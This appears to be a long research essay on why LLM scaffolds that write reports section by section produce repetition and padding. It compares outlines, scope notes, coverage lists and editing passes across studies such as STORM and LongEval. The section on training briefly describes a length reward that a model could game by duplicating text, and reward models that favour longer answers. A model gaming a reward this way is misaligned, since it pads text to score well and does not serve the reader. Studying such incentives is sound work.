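Giving the model less of its earlier output may keep it from following that output when the task has changed. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compares chat replies written with the full conversation and with reduced versions of it. In one conversation, the model's first reply was 36,000 characters long and contained a large piece of code. The user's fourth message asked for an unrelated function that would split a text roughly every 600 words. With the full conversation, the model reused its old code and didn't write the requested function. With a one-sentence summary of the first reply, it wrote the function. A report depends on its earlier sections much more than this request depended on the old code, so a summary of those sections is more likely to leave out something the model needs.

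### A scope note

Scope notes, unlike a coverage list, allow the scaffold to write all the sections at once. A planning call lists the points the document needs and assigns each one to a single section. Every writing call then receives the points its section should explain and those it should leave to others. For section 4 of the battery report, the note might read:

- Explain here how a factory makes electrolyte sheets, presses the layers together and keeps out moisture.
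- Leave the definition of a solid electrolyte to section 1.
- Leave the comparison of ceramics and polymers to section 2.
- Leave the reason that gaps block ions to section 3.
- Leave the price of equipment and materials to section 6.

The section could then begin:

"A factory forms the electrolyte into a thin sheet and presses it against the electrodes hard enough to keep them in contact."

This version leaves out "the gaps described in section 3" because the model doesn't have the text of section 3 and can't check how it describes them. But the note can keep section 4 from making section 6's main point too early, if the model follows it. A coverage list can't do that because section 6 hasn't been written yet.

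*SearchArt* describes a partial version of this approach. Its scaffold clears the research history before writing begins and gives each chapter call an instruction defining its scope. The paper doesn't mention a list of points to leave to other chapters, so the scaffold restricts each chapter mainly by withholding the evidence tagged for the others.

Filtering the evidence for each chapter should reduce repeated findings more than repeated background. The model can define a solid electrolyte from its training, without a source, so every chapter could still include the definition. *SearchArt* does not claim that isolating the chapters reduces repetition. *ViDR*, which selects evidence for each section from the citations in its outline, claims less interference from other sections' evidence but does not claim less repetition either.

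The planner can also check the outline for overlap before the model writes any sections. SearchArt's planner reviews the outline for missing information and weak evidence, and a similar review could look for points or sources that appear under several headings. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) takes a simpler approach, instructing the model to use four to eight main chapters, usually five to seven, and not to put closely related material in separate chapters when subsections would do. Under that rule, the two sections on the four kinds of earner in Singh's sample should have been one.

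No plan can cover everything that a section will add. Sources on safety and sources on electrode contact might both describe how thin threads of lithium can grow through a ceramic and short-circuit the cell. If a plan written before the research doesn't assign these threads to one section, sections 3 and 5 might both explain them. A plan written after the research will miss fewer points, but a model can still add an explanation from its training that isn't in any of the sources.

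SurveyGen-I deals with this by revising its plan as it writes. It groups subsections into stages by their dependencies and writes those in each stage in parallel. After each stage, a model compares the finished text with the rest of the outline and looks for redundancy, missing ideas and poor ordering. It can then merge, delete, rename or reorder the unwritten subsections, or add new ones. If the first stage of the battery report had already explained the lithium threads, the model could remove them from a later section, but it could do nothing about two sections in the same stage that both explained them.

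Chen and colleagues tested the system with and without these revisions. The scores, apparently out of 5, came from an LLM judge.

| Score | With plan revisions | With a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 4.71 | 4.57 |
| Relevance | 4.86 | 4.71 |
| Structure | 4.71 | 4.29 |
| Synthesis | 4.86 | 4.43 |
| Consistency | 4.71 | 4.43 |
| Overall | 4.77 | 4.49 |

The scores for structure and synthesis (how well a survey combines its sources) fell the most. That is plausible for a change that merges and reorders subsections, but the test was probably very small. Every score above the overall average is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that the judge gave whole-number marks to only seven surveys. If so, the consistency score fell by two marks in total across the seven. The judge was GPT-4o mini, the same model that wrote the surveys.

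None of the scores measures repetition directly. Chen and colleagues say that writing isolated subsections in parallel often produces redundant content, but they don't count it in either version. The system also edits the complete draft at the end, which could have removed some of the repetition that a fixed plan failed to prevent. The ablation left the memory of earlier text in place, so it tests the value of revising the scope, not the value of that memory.

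A scope note, like a coverage list, can also leave a section with too little material. Suppose section 4 has a quota of 1,000 words, and the note assigns 300 words of its usual background to other sections. Unless the scaffold also lowers the quota, the model has to find 300 words of new material about manufacturing or pad the section. In the writing prompt, Singh tells the model to stay concise when evidence is limited but also to roughly match the depth and detail of other sections, and the second instruction encourages the model to fill the space. Jia and colleagues handle this better for charts by letting the model decline to draw one when the evidence doesn't support it. A scaffold could similarly let the model end a text section early or suggest merging it with another.

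A list, a summary or a scope note does not by itself stop the model from writing each section as a complete article. Singh's sample shows that a small model may not follow a separate instruction to avoid this.

### What the shorter versions cost

A ten-section report with 60 tokens of list for each finished section needs

60 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9) = 2,700

tokens of list across all its calls. With sections of 1,500 tokens, the full earlier text would take 67,500, or 25 times as many. The table compares the options for two lengths of report. It assumes a running summary of 300 tokens from the second section onwards and a scope note of 60 tokens for each section.

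| What the calls receive | Tokens for 10 sections | Tokens for 40 sections | Can run in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full earlier text | 67,500 | 1,170,000 | No |
| Coverage list | 2,700 | 46,800 | No |
| Running summary | 2,700 | 11,700 | No |
| Every section's scope note | 6,000 | 96,000 | Yes |
| Only the section's own scope note | 600 | 2,400 | Yes |

The coverage list grows with the report, reaching 2,340 tokens by the last call of a 40-section report. By then, most entries have little to do with the new section, so the scaffold may need to select the relevant ones. The running summary stays the same length, so in a long report it uses fewer tokens but loses more detail.

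These figures leave out the tokens used to make the list. If a separate call extracts the points from each of the first nine sections, those calls read 13,500 tokens and write 540 tokens of entries. The total reading rises to 16,200 tokens, still less than a quarter of what the full text requires. The call that writes each section could instead add the entries at the end, and the scaffold could remove them before assembling the report. That avoids the extra reading, though a separate call may be better at finding unplanned points in the section.

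The list saves less when the provider reuses its work on the beginning of a prompt. If each call receives the full earlier text, only 13,500 of the 67,500 tokens are new, and the separate extraction calls read the same number. The saving therefore depends on what the provider charges for the other 54,000. For a ten-section report, it may be too small to justify losing the earlier wording and examples.

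A scaffold can also combine these methods. In Nomad, Jia and colleagues give each call the outline, the report's main line of argument, a description of the new section and all the text written so far. This uses as many tokens as ordinary serial expansion, but the description and outline also give some guidance about later sections. Giving each call a scope note and a coverage list instead would use fewer tokens, 3,300 for the ten-section report, not counting the extraction. The note would reserve material for later sections, and the list would include points that earlier sections had made outside their assigned scope. The scaffold would still have to write the sections in order, or at least in stages.

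## Removing repetition after the sections are joined

A scaffold can also let the section calls repeat one another and then remove the repetition with an editing call. Unlike the section calls, the editing call can have the whole draft in its prompt. If sections 3 and 5 of the battery report explain the same thing, the model can compare the two explanations and choose between them.

### STORM's deletion step

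*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes STORM, a system that writes an article's sections in parallel, joins them, and then, in a separate call, tells the model to delete repeated information from the whole article. STORM makes the outline from simulated conversations between writers with different interests and an expert who answers from web sources. It retrieves sources for each section before writing it. It also has the model write a summary for the top of the article.

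Shao and colleagues didn't test how well the deletion works. They ran versions of STORM without the writers' different perspectives, without the back-and-forth of the conversations, and without the outline, but they never ran one without the deletion call or compared articles before and after it.

Ten experienced Wikipedia editors compared STORM's articles on 20 topics with those of a simpler system that also wrote section by section. On a seven-point scale, they rated STORM's articles 4.00 on average for organisation and the other system's 3.25. STORM's step for deleting repetition from the joined article may have contributed to the difference, but STORM also researched its topics differently, and Shao and colleagues don't say whether the simpler system had a deletion step.

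The editors' main complaints were about emotional or biased language (12 times) and links between unrelated facts (11 times). Repetition isn't among the five types of complaint that Shao and colleagues list. That is mildly encouraging, but the experiment limited articles to about 3,000 words, which leaves less room for repetition than a long report does. One editor did object to a digression about the rock band KISS, because a link to Wikipedia's article on the band would have been enough.

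The sample article that Shao and colleagues print, about the drummer Taylor Hawkins, still contains repetition. The section on his early life ends by saying that he began his professional career playing for the singer Alanis Morissette, and the next section opens with the same point. Three passages mention that Brian May and Roger Taylor of Queen were guests on albums by Hawkins's side project, the Coattail Riders. One section also gives 2005 as the year that band formed, while another gives 2004. Deleting either statement would remove the repetition but hide the disagreement, so an editor should check the sources first.

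*STORM*'s duplicate-removal step is optional. The code repository's instructions include a command for reproducing the paper's results, which turns the step on, and a quick-start command, which doesn't include that setting. When other researchers compare their systems with STORM, its articles may therefore not have gone through this step.

### Editing one duplicated explanation

Suppose the finished battery report contains the following invented sentences, each with a citation to one source.

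| Section | Sentence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Where contact is poor, current concentrates at the few points that touch. | A |
| 3 | Thin threads of lithium can grow from those points through the ceramic and short-circuit the cell. | A |
| 5 | Lithium can form fine filaments that cross the electrolyte and connect the electrodes. | B |
| 5 | These filaments grow faster when the cell charges quickly. | B |
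| 5 | That is why the manufacturer limits the charging speed. | C |

The editor first has to notice that "threads" and "filaments" refer to the same thing, and that the first sentence of section 5 repeats a point from section 3. A model with the whole report in its prompt may miss this, so a scaffold could compare paragraphs in pairs, as Fan and colleagues do, and give the editing call a list of likely matches.

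The editor must then decide which explanation to keep. Section 3 uses the threads to show why poor contact is dangerous, and someone reading in order reaches it first, so the full explanation should stay there. Section 5 should keep its new point, that fast charging makes the threads grow faster. If section 3 had mentioned the threads only in passing, the editor could have cut that mention and left the explanation in section 5.

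Deleting the first sentence of section 5 leaves "These filaments" with nothing to refer to. The editor can change the next sentence to "The lithium threads described in section 3 grow faster when the cell charges quickly." This repairs the reference and uses the same word as section 3, "threads". The last sentence needs no change, because "That" still refers to the faster growth.

The deleted sentence cited source B, and the revised sentence still does. The editor might want to add B to the sentence about threads in section 3 as a second piece of evidence. But that sentence also claims that the threads start at the points of contact, and B may support only their existence. The editor would have to check B before adding it, or split the sentence into two claims.

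Shao and colleagues found similar problems in STORM's citations. A language model judged that the cited sources didn't support about 15 percent of sentences. One of the researchers examined unsupported sentences from ten articles and found that the most common error was an unjustified link between separate pieces of information. The researchers didn't test whether the deletion call caused any of these errors, but an editor who merges two cited sentences could easily introduce one.

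### Rewriting the report or changing a few passages

If the editing call rewrites the joined report, it has to return nearly all of it. An example in the *STORM* repository limits the model that polishes the article to 3,000 output tokens, or about 2,250 words. The 8,000-word battery report would need about 10,700 tokens. Current models can return much more than that, so the limit matters less than it did in 2024. Rewriting is still wasteful because the model has to reproduce 7,800 words to remove 200. It may also change sentences that were fine or drop their citations.

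A scaffold can instead ask the model for a list of changes, each with the old text and its replacement, and then apply them to the draft. For the lithium threads, the model would return two old sentences and one new one, 36 words in all. The scaffold could reject a change if the old text didn't occur exactly once in the draft, and warn the editor if a change removed the only citation of a source. The model still has to read the whole report, because a sentence several paragraphs later may depend on the deleted one.

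An example on Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers of Wikipedia's software track their work, contains edits in this format, apparently written by a language model. In an article on Geneston, a commune in western France, one edit deletes the Breton name as "redundant information", although nothing else in the sentence gives that name. Another replaces "is twinned with" with "has twinning agreements with", which is longer and adds nothing. A list of small changes doesn't prevent such mistakes, but it makes them easy for a person to find and reject.

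### Sending weak sections back

Cutting repetition doesn't add material that a section lacks. If 600 of the 1,000 words in the battery report's cost section restate other sections, an editor who cuts them leaves 400 words and possibly no explanation of how prices could fall. In the AutoSurvey example, four subsections made largely the same claims, so cutting the repeats would leave one argument and three nearly empty subsections. Sometimes the shorter version is right because the sources support nothing more, but the scaffold has to recheck the sources or search for new ones to find out.

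*CogGen* describes a scaffold that compares the section plans before parallel calls write the sections, removes overlap and adjusts the boundaries between them. After writing, another model call, the reviewer, reads the complete draft and suggests changes to the outline. The scaffold then plans and writes again, but accepts the new version only if the reviewer's estimate of its quality rises by a set amount. It collects all the conflicts between sections before changing anything, because correcting section 1 to fit section 5 can create a new conflict between them and start a cycle of corrections.

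In a CogGen report on the safest and cleanest sources of energy, the reviewer found that section 2.1 and chapter 6 overlapped in their conclusions about which sources were cleanest. The revised plan for section 2.1 kept the detailed emissions data and the methods, but left the overall ranking to chapter 6. Ordinary serial expansion can't revise an earlier section this way.

Later text prompted 13.3 percent of CogGen's outline changes. Its designers examined each of these changes and found none harmful, though they were judging their own system.

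GPT-5 compared reports from CogGen without the review loop to reports from the full system on 40 topics, using a scale on which 0.5 means equal quality. The average in the last column also includes two scores for how well charts and text work together.

| Version | Organisation | Depth | Relevance | Average of five scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| No review loop | 0.461 | 0.455 | 0.489 | 0.468 |
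| GPT-4.1 with search | 0.472 | 0.408 | 0.488 | 0.412 |

Without the review loop, the scores for organisation and depth fell noticeably, but relevance hardly changed. Of the five scores, relevance is the closest to a measure of surplus text, because it covers whether a report leaves out distracting details. The loop therefore seems to have improved structure and analysis more than it reduced surplus text. But repetition was not scored separately, and it is unclear whether the version without the loop still compared the section plans before writing. If it did, that comparison may already have removed much of the overlap.

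The loop doesn't seem to take long. CogGen took 20.5 minutes per report on average, including 16.9 minutes to find and summarise sources. Planning, writing and revising took the other 3.6.

Zhang, Hu and Ou (2026), in *GEIS*, use a simpler procedure. After drafting a complete article, the model audits it for structure, factual consistency, clarity, practical usefulness and fit with the audience. It then removes redundant parts, revises thin sections and adds missing evidence or examples. The audit's listed checks don't include repetition, so the model may start refining the draft without having checked for it.

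On 20 topics, articles written with GEIS averaged 82.1 points out of 100, compared with 74.1 for the default writing procedure in the same software. GPT-5.4 wrote both sets and Qwen 3.5 Plus judged them. Zhang and colleagues didn't test GEIS without the audit or refine stage. GEIS also had its own planning stage and separate tools for web research and images, so any of these could have produced the difference.

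GEIS scored higher than STORM too, with 28.2 points to 22.6 for structure and 30.6 to 28.4 for content, each out of 35. Zhang and colleagues mention STORM's research, outlining and section writing, but don't say whether they turned on its duplicate removal.

A further experiment added eight rules to GEIS's writing instructions, based on recurring criticisms of its articles. On a rubric covering only structure and content, the average score rose from 82.90 to 86.95 out of 100, and content accounted for 3.85 of the 4.05 points gained. Some of the rules require more sources and citations, which should add substance. Others require deeper sections and a conclusion, and a model can meet those rules with padding. The rubric doesn't score repetition separately, so the higher total doesn't show that the articles became less repetitive.

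### Parallel research with a single writer

A scaffold can avoid joining sections by dividing up the research but not the writing. LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025) describes switching to this design after writing sections in parallel had produced disjoint reports. In the new version, a supervising agent divides the request into subtopics, and other agents research them in parallel. Each research agent writes up its findings with citations and leaves out irrelevant search results. A single call then writes the report from all the findings.

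If two agents define a solid electrolyte in their findings, the writing call has both definitions in its prompt and needs to include only one. LangChain kept the research parallel because a single agent did worse on requests with several subtopics. When the agent compared three AI companies' approaches to safety, for example, every new search added material on all three, and it tended to research each company less deeply.

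LangChain gives no scores from before or after the change. Its account is still useful because its developers tried both arrangements, but they compared a single writer only with section calls that they describe as poorly coordinated.

Two experiments roughly compare writing an article in one pass with writing it section by section. When Shao and colleagues removed STORM's outline, GPT-4 wrote the entire article directly from the research conversations. An LLM judge gave these articles 4.87 out of 5 for organisation, slightly above the full system's 4.82, but coverage fell from 4.88 to 4.37 and relevance from 4.45 to 3.35. In CogGen's test, GPT-4.1 with search seems to have written each report in one pass. Its reports scored slightly higher for organisation than reports whose sections were written in parallel without review, but lower for depth.

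Both results suggest that a report written in one pass can be organised about as well as one whose sections are written in parallel, but may include less. However, another one-pass system in the STORM study, which searched only for the topic itself, scored just 4.22 for organisation. In both comparisons, the systems also differed in more than the number of writing calls.

FS-Researcher's section calls were probably better coordinated than LangChain's, which could explain why FS-Researcher got better results from writing by section while LangChain got better results from a single writer.

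If a report is too long for one reply, the designer might need a separate writing call for each chapter, and the scaffold would again have to prevent or remove repetition between chapters.

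## Does an outline remove low-effort reuse or move it?

Earlier text, coverage lists and editing calls reduce repetition by giving a model information about the other sections. They may do less to reduce low-effort reuse, which means filling space with text that is easy to produce from the prompt or from habit when new relevant material is available. "Low effort" describes the text, not the model's motives. For example, the cost section of the battery report might define a solid electrolyte again but leave out the ten price estimates in its sources.

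An outline might only move such text. A model that pads the second half of a long report might, when given an outline, pad the end of every section instead. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Models pad and repeat themselves when they write a long text in one pass.
2. An outline supplies the plan that such a text lacks.
3. Sections written from an outline still contain restatement and padding.
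4. So the lack of a plan was not the whole cause.

Even if every step is right, it doesn't follow that the outline moved the filler. An outline could remove all the original filler while separate calls create new filler for another reason. Showing that the filler moved would require evidence that the same cause produced it in both places.

### Long texts written in one pass

When asked for long texts, models from 2024 often didn't pad them, because they stopped early. When Bai and colleagues asked eight models for up to 30,000 words, the replies were far too short, but almost none were repetitive.

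*LongEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared writing an article in one pass with writing it section by section. A model summarised each section of a human-written article in four or five sentences, and these summaries became the plan for a new article. A model then wrote the new article from the plan, either all at once or one section per call with the earlier sections in the prompt. An LLM judge scored each article for redundancy, with higher scores meaning less repetition. The table gives the results for research papers, the only type of article tested both ways. The length score is roughly the percentage of the requested length that the model wrote.

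| Model | Length, direct | Redundancy score, direct | Redundancy score, by section |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21 | 82 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13 | 81 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58 | 40 | 72 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 17 | 67 | 72 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 28 | 69 | 70 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 55 | 50 | 60 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 17 | 73 | 60 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 18 | 75 | 62 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that direct writing produces short and highly redundant texts. Their scores don't support the claim about redundancy for five of the nine models, which repeated themselves less when writing in one pass. But those five wrote about a fifth of the requested length or less, which left little room for repetition. The only two models that wrote more than half the requested length, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3.3-70B, had the worst scores in the table, 40 and 50. The first step of the argument seems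 right for models that write at length, though two models are a small sample.

Both versions included the plan, so the comparison tests the effect of splitting the work, not of having an outline. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3.3-70B repeated themselves when writing in one pass, even though the prompt contained a plan for every section. This counts against the planning-deficit account, the view that models repeat and pad because they cannot plan the whole text. A defender could answer that a model may have a plan and still fail to follow it for several thousand words.

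For these two models, writing by section raised the redundancy score (higher means less redundant), so the repetition seems to have decreased instead of moving. But the score may not measure repetition between sections, which is where the filler would have gone. To check their judge, Wu and colleagues replaced some sections in Qwen2.5-72B's articles with sections from other generated articles. Unrelated sections have little to repeat from one another, so the score should have risen as they replaced more. It was 72 with no replacements, 79 with half the sections replaced and 70 with 90 percent replaced. Wu and colleagues interpret this stability as a sign that the score is robust, but it could equally mean that the judge was mostly scoring wordiness within sections.

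### What an outline adds

If an outline supplies a missing plan, planned texts should be better. Several experiments have tested this, with mixed results.

Bai and colleagues trained two versions of a model on articles that AgentWrite had produced. In one version, each training article began with its plan, so the model learned to write a plan first. Quality was almost the same, at 81.8 out of 100 with plans and 82.3 without. With plans, the score rose from 80.2 to 85.2 on requests for 2,000 to 4,000 words but fell from 77.3 to 75.0 on longer requests, where a plan should matter most. Each group had only about 30 requests, so these differences could be chance. AgentWrite had also planned all the training articles, so both versions learned from planned text. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to plan without writing the plan out.

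Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a clearer benefit in *Integrating Planning into Single-Turn Long-Form Text Generation*. They trained one version of Gemini Pro on articles alone and another on articles together with summaries, outlines and key points that a separate model had extracted from them. When human raters compared the two versions' articles, the one trained with plans won 3.60 times for each loss on science news and 1.56 times on Wikipedia articles. On coherence and organisation, the ratios were 4.25 for science news and 1.10 for Wikipedia.

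The benefit was therefore larger for the shorter texts. The science news articles in the dataset averaged 694 tokens, while the Wikipedia articles had at least 1,000 words. We would expect the opposite if the problem were that the model can't plan long texts. However, the tasks also differed in their inputs, because the model had a research paper to summarise for each news article but only a topic for each Wikipedia article.

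Liang and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash without any such training. When they prompted it to write a plan first, its article's overlap with the human-written one fell from 43.93 to 40.62 on one version of ROUGE, so asking for a plan doesn't automatically produce a better text.

Planning appeared to help much more in *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025). The paper trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely. One version wrote its answer directly, and another first wrote out its thinking, including an outline. On a rating scale like the one used in chess, the thinking version reached about 1,200 and the direct version about 700, which implies that the thinking version would win about 95 percent of comparisons. But its instructions also asked it to reflect, consider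 several approaches and revise, so the outline may not account for most of the difference.

In the system that Choubey and colleagues built to prepare salespeople for meetings, the outline mainly affected what the report covered. Without the outline, the coverage score fell from 4.31 to 3.80, while readability only fell from 3.70 to 3.64. Searches and other tool calls also fell from 417 to 255, so part of the loss in coverage probably came from doing less research.

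These experiments show that planning can improve a text, but none of them counted repeated points, so they don't show that it reduces filler. A defender of the planning-deficit account can also reject the second step of the argument, because an ordinary outline lists topics without assigning each point to a section. If the outline supplied only part of the plan, the account would predict filler in the sections.

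### Separate calls add a cause of their own

The main objection to the relocation argument is to its third step. When a model expands each section without seeing the others, it could define a solid electrolyte eight times solely because it lacks that information, which it would have when writing in one pass. The repetition would then not be evidence about whether the model can plan or whether training rewarded filler.

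Missing information can't easily explain the repetition that remains when a system puts the earlier sections in the prompt. AgentWrite does this, and it still restated earlier content and ended most sections with a summary or outlook. LongEval also included the earlier text, and its sections scored between 60 and 72 for redundancy. In the judge's instructions, 5 out of 10 means a small amount of repetition, and 7 means no repetitive sections but some redundancy in meaning.

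Other causes could together explain all the restated explanations and closing summaries that remained in AgentWrite's texts. The model may repeat an explanation because it uses a long prompt poorly and overlooks a definition several pages back, or because two headings require the same explanation. It may add closing summaries because it follows a convention of the genre, since many human-written textbook chapters and reports end with one.

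None of these causes shows low-effort reuse, because reuse is low-effort only if the model had something new and relevant to write instead. Neither Bai and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues checked whether the model had such material.

One of LongEval's examples avoids several of these difficulties. Given a four-point plan for a paper's abstract, InternLM2.5-20B wrote five paragraphs, the last of which begins "In summary" and mostly repeats the others. An abstract comes first, so the model had no earlier section to overlook or repeat. Genre is also a poor explanation, because abstracts don't normally end with a summary of themselves. But the prompt included a length target and only four points, so the model may have run out of material. Qwen2.5-72B covered the same plan in two paragraphs, which suggests the prompt didn't force a model to pad.

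### Padding without an outline

Short answers to single questions need little planning and no section calls, so studying them is another way to separate the explanations. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 363 Stack Overflow questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to specify digital circuits. For each question, one of four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, wrote an answer without special instructions. Nineteen engineers then compared the models' answers with the human answers that the askers had accepted.

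| Judgement | Model answers | Accepted human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 65.7% | 4.4% |
| Verbose | 69.1% | 5.8% |
| Preferred for readability | 58.3% | 35.1% |

The figures for redundancy and verbosity measure different things. "Redundant" usually meant that the model offered several alternative solutions where the human gave one. A model that can't test the circuit may have good reason to list three possible faults, so the extra solutions aren't necessarily filler. But in one answer about a program that wouldn't compile, the third "solution" only combined the corrections from the first two. "Verbose" meant that the answer contained background, summaries or other material the question didn't call for, so the 69.1 percent figure for verbosity is the better evidence of padding.

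The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The engineers could see which answer came from a model, which may have influenced their judgements, and only one engineer judged most of the questions. A second person relabelled some of the answers and agreed 91.5 percent of the time on average. Accepted answers are also a favourable sample of human writing, because someone chose each one as the answer that solved the problem.

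Even allowing for this, padding was common in answers written without an outline. Neither missing sections nor an inability to organise thousands of words can explain that padding, so it is the best evidence that models pad for reasons unrelated to long documents. It doesn't show how much of the padding in a long report has the same cause, because a report can state its audience, whereas a question on a website leaves unclear how much the reader knows.

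Hu and colleagues also removed much of the excess by using several model calls to criticise each answer's solutions and cut its background. On average, the number of solutions fell from 4.00 to 2.51 and the length of the other material fell by 31 percent, while an LLM judge's scores for both parts rose. So by that judge's standard, the models could have given shorter answers without losing quality.

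### How training could produce the habit

The learned-incentive account holds only if models can pick up a habit of repeating and padding from training, and if that training rewarded it.

The models that Bai and colleagues trained on AgentWrite's articles support the first part, because they wrote in one pass but shared some of the articles' faults. One scored higher than the ordinary chat version of the same model on academic texts (88.1 against 83.0) but lower on literature and creative writing (76.1 against 82.6). Bai and colleagues suspect that writing the training examples in separate sections broke up their narratives.

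In this case, a fault could have moved from section calls to single-pass writing, the opposite direction from the one in the relocation argument. But the models learned mainly by imitating examples, so the case shows that a habit can be passed on but doesn't show that anyone rewarded it.

A reward can also favour repetition directly. In *LongWriter-Zero*, one of three rewards depends on length. For a 3,000-word essay, any length from 2,700 to 3,300 words earns the full reward of 1, and a shorter text earns its length divided by 2,700. A 1,350-word essay would earn 0.5, and pasting in a second copy would raise its length reward to 1. Wu and colleagues expected models to exploit this by writing nearly identical paragraphs, so they added a penalty for paragraphs with overlapping meaning. They don't report training a model without the penalty, so the paper doesn't show how strongly a model responds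 to the incentive.

Developers train most models with less explicit rewards. They often use a reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 between an answer's length and its reward, even in reward models trained to avoid a length bias.

LLM judges can show a similar pattern. In a test on medical questions in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average and scored 0.59 points more on a rubric. The test compared answers to the same question, ranked and scored by the same judge, and adjusted for which model wrote them. In simulated conversations, doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.66 to 3.00 places.

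Longer answers don't always score higher. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found correlations of at most 0.15 between length and a judge's score. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the specially trained models but scored no higher, and the top-rated answers were shorter than those rated one point lower.

None of these correlations shows that judges reward padding, because a longer answer may contain more information, such as a side effect that a shorter medical answer omits. A better test would add only sentences that carry no information to an answer and have the judge score it again. A preference for length also affects a model's writing only if developers use that preference to train the model.

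In Hu and colleagues' study, engineers preferred the models' answers for readability but marked most of them as redundant or verbose. This makes the incentive more plausible, because developers who train models on preferences like these could reward padding without intending to. But the engineers chose the more readable answer, which may not be the one they would rather have received, and the answers may have been easier to read for reasons other than their length.

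### An experiment to separate the causes

A better experiment would change one possible cause at a time and always give the model new material. Suppose the model writes the battery report in eight sections, and every call includes the same 480 facts about solid-state batteries. A person has checked that each section has many more relevant facts than it can explain. If a section then restates an earlier point or adds an empty summary, a lack of material can't be the cause.

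The experiment would vary three things:

- **Visible text:** each call receives no other sections, a coverage list, or the full earlier text.
- **Length:** each section has a fixed quota, or the model decides when to stop.
- **Headings:** some headings need the same facts, or each fact belongs under only one heading.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions of the report. To keep the calls comparable, the model would write the sections in the same order for every version, including those written without access to earlier text.

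The reports should have the same total length, because longer ones have more room for filler. A pilot could find the length that the versions without quotas usually reach. If that is 7,200 words, each section in the other versions would get a quota of 900. The researchers could then generate several drafts of each version without quotas and keep those within 5 percent of 7,200 words. They should choose these before anyone reads them and report the lengths of the rejected drafts, since if the model often stops early without a quota, that is evidence that quotas cause padding.

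With 20 topics, the experiment would produce 240 reports. Each would have 28 pairs of sections, so an LLM judge would make 6,720 comparisons, using a scale such as the one Fan and colleagues designed. Human readers who don't know which version they are reading could check a sample and count surplus mentions. They should mark padding separately, because comparing sections would miss a summary that repeats only its own section.

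The researchers would also count the relevant facts each section left out. Some facts will inevitably go unused because the model receives more than it can fit, so it is useful to compare the filler in each section with the facts that could have replaced it.

The three explanations predict different results.

| Change | Missing information | Planning deficit | Learned incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
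| Add a coverage list or the earlier text | Restatement falls sharply | Restatement falls slightly | Some points return in new words, and padding remains |
| Remove the quotas | Little change | Some fall, because the model no longer has to spread its material over a set length | Little change, because sections still run long |
| Separate the headings | Small fall, but shared definitions remain | Large fall in restatement | Little change in openings and closing summaries |
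| Make all three changes | Almost no restatement | Little restatement or padding | Padding remains while relevant facts go unused |

The last row matters most, because giving the model the earlier text, separate headings and no quotas leaves few likely causes of filler besides a learned incentive. If sections still ended in summaries, that would support the learned-incentive account. If the filler mostly disappeared, the researchers could use the other versions to see which change had removed it. The causes may also act together. For example, separate headings may help only when the model can see the earlier sections.

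Two further checks could test explanations that the twelve versions leave open. The researchers could test for poor use of a long prompt by giving the model each restated passage with the earlier sections and asking whether those sections already made the point. If the model usually finds the earlier passage, inability to find it is a less likely cause of the restatement, although the model might still have overlooked it while writing. They could test for the effect of genre by asking experienced writers to write some of the same sections from the same facts. If the writers end sections with summaries as often as the model does, the model may be following an ordinary convention.

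Even a clear result in the last row wouldn't prove that rewards caused the padding, because a model can learn the same habit by imitating its training examples. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to train copies of one model on the same examples with different rewards, such as one that favours length and one that doesn't, and run the experiment on each copy.

### When filler has moved and when it is new

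All twelve versions use an outline, so comparing them can explain the filler in section calls but can't show whether it moved there. Testing that requires two more versions of the same length, both written in one pass from the same facts, one with the outline and one without. Adding them would separate the effect of the outline from the effect of splitting the work.

The table shows two invented results for a 7,200-word report. The figures are the number of words of low-effort reuse, wherever they occur.

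| Version | The filler moved | Section calls created new filler |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, no outline | 900 | 900 |
| One pass, with the outline | 850 | 200 |
| Section calls without earlier text | 900 | 900 |
| Section calls with earlier text, separate headings and no quotas | 800 | 200 |

Comparing only the first and third rows would not distinguish the two results, because in both columns the total is still 900 words after the outline and section calls. In the right-hand column, the outline removed most of the original filler, and separate calls then added 700 words that disappear once the model has the earlier text and better instructions. In the left-hand column, neither the outline nor the better section calls have much effect. The filler has moved if it was spread through the second half of the one-pass report and now appears at the end of each section.

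In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used a similar comparison to study training. They trained a small model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token to discourage long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the change. They call this bias substitution because training replaced one undesirable feature with another.

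An outline doesn't retrain the model, so their result isn't evidence that outlines move filler. Their method is still useful, because measuring only the length of the answers would have made the penalty look like a success. Counting repetition only within sections could likewise miss filler that an outline has moved between them.

They also distinguish changes that only move a fault from changes that move it and improve the overall result. An outline could do the latter. If the report still had 800 words of filler but covered twice as many relevant facts, the outline would be worth using even though it had moved the filler rather than removed it.

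Low-effort reuse can also fall because another fault replaces it. If an instruction to omit summaries led the model to invent price estimates, the report would contain less reuse but be less reliable. The researchers should count this as a new fault, even if the same pressure to fill space produced both, because a reader can skip a redundant summary but may act on a false price.
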